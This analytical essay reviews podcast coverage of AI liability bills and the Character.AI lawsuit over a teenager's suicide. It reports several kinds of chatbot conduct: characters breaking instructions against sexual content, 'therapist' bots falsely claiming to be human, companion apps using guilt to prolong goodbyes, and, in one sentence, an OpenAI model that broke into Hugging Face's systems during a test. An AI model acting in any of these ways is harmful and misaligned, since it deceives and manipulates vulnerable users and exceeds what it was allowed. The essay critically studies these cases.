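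A lawsuit can take years, by which time the model it concerns may be several generations old. AI has kept improving, though Gary Marcus predicted on the show on 26 September that progress would flatten, which would have given courts more time. Two weeks before he spoke, OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and that method brought large gains. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to encryption after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

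### Who gains from the rules

On 26 August, while California's legislature was still debating SB 1047, the show discussed technology lobbying with Margaret O'Mara, a historian of Silicon Valley, and Brody Mullins, a journalist who co-wrote a history of Washington's lobbyists. The fight over the bill was an example of such lobbying. One of its loudest opponents was the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owned stakes in many AI start-ups and had led a $150 million investment in Character.AI.

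OpenAI opposed SB 1047 too, partly on the grounds that such rules should be federal. In April 2026 it supported a state bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). That bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), would shield developers from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It would lapse if overlapping federal rules were adopted, so OpenAI's support for it is compatible with its argument against SB 1047, but both positions would also have spared the company costs.

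SB 3444 defines critical harms to include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. Oddly, this means a developer might be immune from lawsuits if its carelessness killed 100 people, but could be sued in the ordinary way if it killed 99.

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) also has a stake in the proposal. It says it is promoting its framework to policymakers across the country, and it counts as progress that two witnesses at a 2024 Senate hearing recommended liability. William Saunders testified at the same hearing. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for much tighter limits on AI, and lawyers who represent victims would earn fees from the new cases.

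### Liability law by December 2026

The AI LEAD Act comes closest to putting CHT's idea into federal law. It defines a developer as someone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a system, the same wording as in CHT's framework. However, the bill is much tougher than the framework.

| | CHT's framework | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Dual-use models and listed high-risk uses | Nearly all AI systems |
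| Can a careful developer be liable? | No | Yes, if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous |
| Harms | To be defined | Physical, financial, reputational and psychological, among others |
| When victims may sue a deployer | Not under the framework | If it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system, or the developer cannot answer for the harm |
| Effect of following safety rules | Court presumes reasonable care | Court may take it into account |

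The bill would also void terms of service that unreasonably limit liability, and courts would presume that a risk is not obvious to a user under 18. A passenger in Moffatt's position could use the bill to sue the chatbot's developer over the lost refund. But if the developer was in court and able to pay, the airline could ask to be dismissed from the federal case, even though the airline was best placed to prevent the error.

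The AI LEAD Act would apply to harm that occurred before it became law. In *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg says this could be unfair to defendants. Courts may never consider that question, since the bill had not advanced past introduction by August 2026 and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills in states including Illinois and New York that would apply product liability to AI. Some states propose making developers and deployers jointly liable, while others offer protection to companies that follow guidance such as NIST's. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in 2025 to shield developers from liability if they disclose how they train and specify their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI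 developers to list training data* (2025).

By the autumn of 2026 Congress was paying more attention to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own and can harm people who never used them. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. A week later Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

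The most ambitious version is in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Their 19 November announcement of an outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentioned civil penalties and emergency powers but not lawsuits by victims. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft that followed would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This fits the case of the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test better than it fits companion chatbots, because the person a chatbot harms is usually its user.

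Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, they would not apply until the second half of 2028. Until then, people harmed by AI will mostly have to rely on existing law, as Sewell Setzer's mother did when she sued Character.AI.

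## The death of Sewell Setzer and the lawsuit against Character.AI

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a lawyer in Florida, sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. *Your Undivided Attention* covered the case in two episodes. On 24 October, in the Center for Humane Technology's *When the "Person" Abusing Your Child is a Chatbot* (2024), Raskin spoke to the journalist Laurie Segall and played her interview with Garcia. On 7 November Harris interviewed Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, and Camille Carlton, by then the Center's policy director.

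The show had already raised the general worry in an August 2023 episode, which the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) reran in September 2024. In it, the psychotherapist Esther Perel warned of "artificial intimacy", her term for technology that substitutes for human closeness and leaves people with less of it. Perel was talking about dating apps and chatbot therapists in general, whereas Garcia's suit concerned one child and one product, so a court could examine it. According to the transcript of the second episode, CHT's *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024), Jain had been expecting such a case "for a long time".

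### What the complaint alleged

Most of what the public knows about Setzer's use of the app comes from Garcia's complaint, which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). He downloaded Character.AI in April 2023 and talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen. The complaint describes romantic and sexual role-play in which the character asked him to stay faithful to it. He wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love. He became withdrawn, left his basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. Setzer died in February 2024.

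Jain said that when Setzer mentioned suicide, the character sometimes discouraged him and sometimes asked about his plans. Her team found no notice telling him where to get help in the conversations available to it. The complaint says he was messaging the character shortly before he died, and treats its replies as encouragement. The replies the court quotes from that exchange stay within the role-play and do not mention suicide, so this part of the case depends on how a 14-year-old understood them. Garcia (2025) said in her Senate testimony, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, that her lawyers had reviewed other messages from his last minutes, but that she had not been allowed to read them because the company called them trade secrets.

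In its notes to the first episode, CHT states as fact that chatbots "abused and manipulated" Setzer for months, though no court has found this. Jain was more careful and accepted that there may have been other factors in Setzer's life. The order of events doesn't show whether the app harmed him. A boy absorbed in an app may drift away from his friends, but a boy who is already unhappy may also retreat into an app, and unhappiness and app use can make each other worse. Garcia would have had to persuade a jury that a safer product would probably have prevented her son's death, which is difficult to show about any suicide. She did not need to prove that the app was the only cause.

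### How the app was supposed to cause harm

Carlton's explanation centred on anthropomorphic design, meaning choices that make software seem human. Some of these choices were made in training the model, which she thought the company had optimised to be highly personal and to pass as a person. A character might apologise for a slow reply by saying it had been having dinner. Other choices were in the interface. The complaint mentions the moving dots that usually show somebody is typing, and the app later added voice calls. Carlton thought the small touches, such as a character begging the user never to leave, mattered most over months of use.

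She said the company did all this intentionally to increase the time users spent on the app, which would make it a case of the race to engagement. The company certainly had that incentive, but some of the design also has a more innocent explanation. People come to the app for fiction, and a Daenerys who keeps mentioning that she is a language model would spoil it. That justifies letting a character speak in character, but it is a much weaker defence of a "therapist" who claims to hold a licence. It does not justify leaving out a helpline notice, which the app could show outside the story.

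Harris added that parents can see what a child posts on Instagram but not what the child tells a chatbot. The contrast is overdrawn, since direct messages on Instagram are private too. But the recipient of a direct message might become alarmed and tell someone. In a conversation with a chatbot, only the company can notice that something is wrong, which is a good reason to expect it to act.

The guests also disputed that users create the characters. A user can supply a name, a picture and a description, but every character runs on the same model, and the description only steers it through a prompt. Jain's team wrote characters with explicit instructions not to kiss or do anything sexual, and she said the model violated these instructions within minutes. In other tests, a user repeatedly said they intended to commit suicide, and no helpline notice appeared. "Therapist" characters insisted that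 they were real people, despite an on-screen notice that everything they said was made up.

Even a few tests like these can show that a failure is possible and that a safeguard is missing or unreliable, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter the problem. The testers were looking for failures and didn't say on air how many attempts they made. They also ran the tests after Setzer's death, by which time the product may have changed. The finding about sexual content is still useful because it undercuts the claim that users control what their characters do.

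User-made characters later caused Garcia more distress. Jain told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that Garcia had found chatbots on the platform imitating her dead son (*‘Social media on steroids’*, 2026). A Character.AI spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that staff moderated characters proactively and were expanding a blocklist to stop users from making characters like these.

The guests' claims about the training data were weaker. Asked why the model was so sexual, Jain answered, "We don't know." Carlton then suggested that it had probably learned from images of child sexual abuse, because the Stanford Internet Observatory had found such images in public datasets. But the Stanford study examined LAION-5B, a collection of images used to train image generators, while Setzer was exchanging text. Romantic fiction and the users' own chats are more likely explanations. The Center for Humane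 Technology's *What Can We Do About Abusive Chatbots?* (2024) prints two corrections to the episode, on app-store age limits and the scope of Section 230, but none about the training data.

### CHT's part in the litigation

Carlton spoke as a participant, referring to "our testing" of the app. In December 2024 the same lawyers filed a second suit, in Texas, for two more families, and a press release carried by Content Engine credited the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) with "expert consultation". CHT and Jain later issued a joint statement welcoming the judge's ruling. CHT's *Litigation Case Study* describes lawsuits as "a powerful tool in tech regulatory efforts".

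Harris thanked CHT's policy team on air for its work, so an attentive listener could have worked out the connection. He also asked whether Setzer had been predisposed to suicide, but nobody in the second episode spoke for the companies. Harris recommended CHT's own liability framework as part of the answer, despite its gap on companion apps.

### Google's role

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a model for open-ended conversation. According to the complaint, Google refused to release the model in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two men left that November to start their own company. Google began selling them computing services in May 2023. In August 2024, Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's model and rehired both founders.

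Harris saw a familiar Silicon Valley practice, in which a large company lets a start-up take risks with a product and buys it back once it has won the market. Jain thought Google had either endorsed the founders' plan or at least known the dangers and supplied the computers anyway.

There is good evidence that the founders left to move faster. Garcia's lawyers quote Shazeer saying on a podcast that they wanted to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can". There is less evidence that Google planned to buy the work back. In a sworn declaration attached to Garcia's testimony, Shazeer said he did not begin to consider returning until about November 2023, and that he also met Meta, OpenAI and xAI before choosing Google. As a defendant, he had reason to give this account, and Garcia's lawyers replied that he had created the company to evade Google's safeguards. Jain also suggested that the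 Google deal explained why Character.AI had raised its app store age rating from 12 to 17 that summer, but she called this "conjecture".

Google said it neither made nor distributed the app. After the Texas suit, it told Michigan Public (2024) that Character.AI was a separate company.

### A product or speech?

Garcia mainly claimed that the app was a defective product and that its makers could have foreseen the harm. Her lawyers pointed to a 2022 paper on LaMDA, co-written by Shazeer, that named safety as the first challenge in building such a model. Carlton and Harris argued that Section 230 should not protect the company because its own model had written the messages. This is a strong argument, though the company might have answered that users write the characters' descriptions. The court never had to decide this issue because the defendants relied mainly on free speech and the claim that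 the app was a service rather than a product.

Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in May 2025. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would justify a trial. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She also dismissed Google's parent company, Alphabet, as a defendant, which Garcia had agreed to. She let the rest of the case proceed.

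Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" in it. She cited a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the driver's app for being distracting. The alleged fault was unrelated to any idea the app conveyed. In Garcia's case, the missing age checks are clearly a matter of design, while a character's remarks about suicide look more like expression. Anthropomorphic design is harder to classify, because when a character tells a user that it loves him, that is dialogue, but it may also be what the company trained the model to produce.

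The companies argued that users had a free-speech right to receive the characters' words, just as they have a right to play video games. Their lawyers warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, the Free Speech Center reported. Conway agreed that the companies could invoke their users' rights, but said she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. She wrote that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether anybody makes an expressive choice when an AI model selects what to remove from a website.

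The law professor Eric Goldman attacked the ruling in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, arguing that words strung together are speech by definition and that the real question is who is speaking. The free speech group FIRE called Conway's analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Goldman is right that the output looks like speech, but that alone would not have protected the companies, since the law has long punished some speech, including false claims made to sell a product. He also argued that lacking age checks cannot make an app defective, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require them. A month after the ruling, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check ages, which weakens his argument at least for sexual material.

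The claims against Google survived on two grounds. Conway held that Google might be liable as the maker of a component if it had contributed its own technology and helped to integrate it. This would not apply if Character.AI had only used methods that Google had published. Google might also be liable for aiding the wrongdoing if it actually knew the product was defective and gave substantial help. Goldman objected that concerns raised inside Google in 2021 did not prove what it knew later, since somebody might have fixed the problems in the meantime. Settling that point would require evidence, which the parties had until May 2026 to gather.

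### The settlement and the bankruptcy

In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings disclosed no terms and no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). By July, Character.AI was describing a "comprehensive settlement" of the families' claims.

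No jury therefore decided whether the app contributed to Setzer's death, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which other judges are free to reject. Garcia had asked for damages, warnings that the platform was unsuitable for minors and limits on the use of their data, according to Insurance Journal (2025). On the podcast, Jain had also raised "disgorgement", which might mean deleting the data the company had gathered from children, or even destroying a model trained on it. She also wanted a moratorium on such chatbots for under-18s. Character.AI nearly did this on its own in November 2025, while the case was pending, when it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters.

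Character.AI's settlement with families did not bind states, and Kentucky sued the company and its founders in January 2026, in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc*. By October the company was in bankruptcy, and 40 attorneys general had filed a notice of their concerns that its limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

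The company then planned a sale for 1 December that would include users' private chats. The chats came from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to Duncan (2026) in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the plan. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the only bidder disclosed by late November was formed a day before the company picked it. The bankruptcy shows a limit of liability as a deterrent, because Shazeer sold his shares back to the company when he left in 2024 and anyone who sues it now must compete with its other creditors.

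### Research on companions and young people

Jain estimates that about 250 people, roughly 80% of them men, have contacted her organisation since May 2024 about harm they blame on chatbots. People who write to a lawyer are not a representative sample of users, so these numbers don't measure how common such harm is.

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the spring of 2025 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*. It found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. About a third found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with friends. The survey counted teenagers who used ChatGPT as a companion as well as those on apps like Character.AI.

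Two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, ran a more systematic test of Character.AI than the one Jain's team had described. Adults using accounts registered to children spent 50 hours talking to 50 characters and logged 669 harmful interactions, or one about every four and a half minutes. The largest category was sexual exploitation and grooming, with 296. The groups chose the characters and decided what counted as harmful, so the rate may not match what a typical child encounters, but it is far too high for these interactions to be a rare malfunction.

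The best evidence for Carlton's claim about clinging characters is *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School (not the Character.AI founder) and colleagues. They examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps. In more than a third, the chatbot responded with a tactic such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People kept talking out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. This supports CHT's distinction between time people spend and time they want to spend, though prolonging a goodbye is far less serious than a mental health crisis.

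Evidence on mental health is less clear. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who spent more time on it were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. Participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Chatbots may also help some users. Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 3% said, without being asked directly, that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. All three studies of users' behaviour and feelings involved adults, so none shows what months of role-play do to a 14-year-old.

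### Laws on companion chatbots

New York and California regulated AI companions without waiting for better studies. New York's law took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect in January 2026. The California law requires operators to tell users that they are talking to software whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise. It also requires a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

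When operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. They must take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

If SB 243 had applied to Setzer, the app would have had to refer him to a crisis service when he wrote about suicide. Much of what Carlton described would still have been legal, including a character that professes love or asks for fidelity. An operator that never learns a user's age also avoids the law's extra duties toward minors. Garcia asked the Senate to go further, with age checks and a ban on "romantic or sensual" output for children. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal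 proposed barring minors from AI companions. From July 2027, operators will also have to report to California each year how often they refer users to crisis services.
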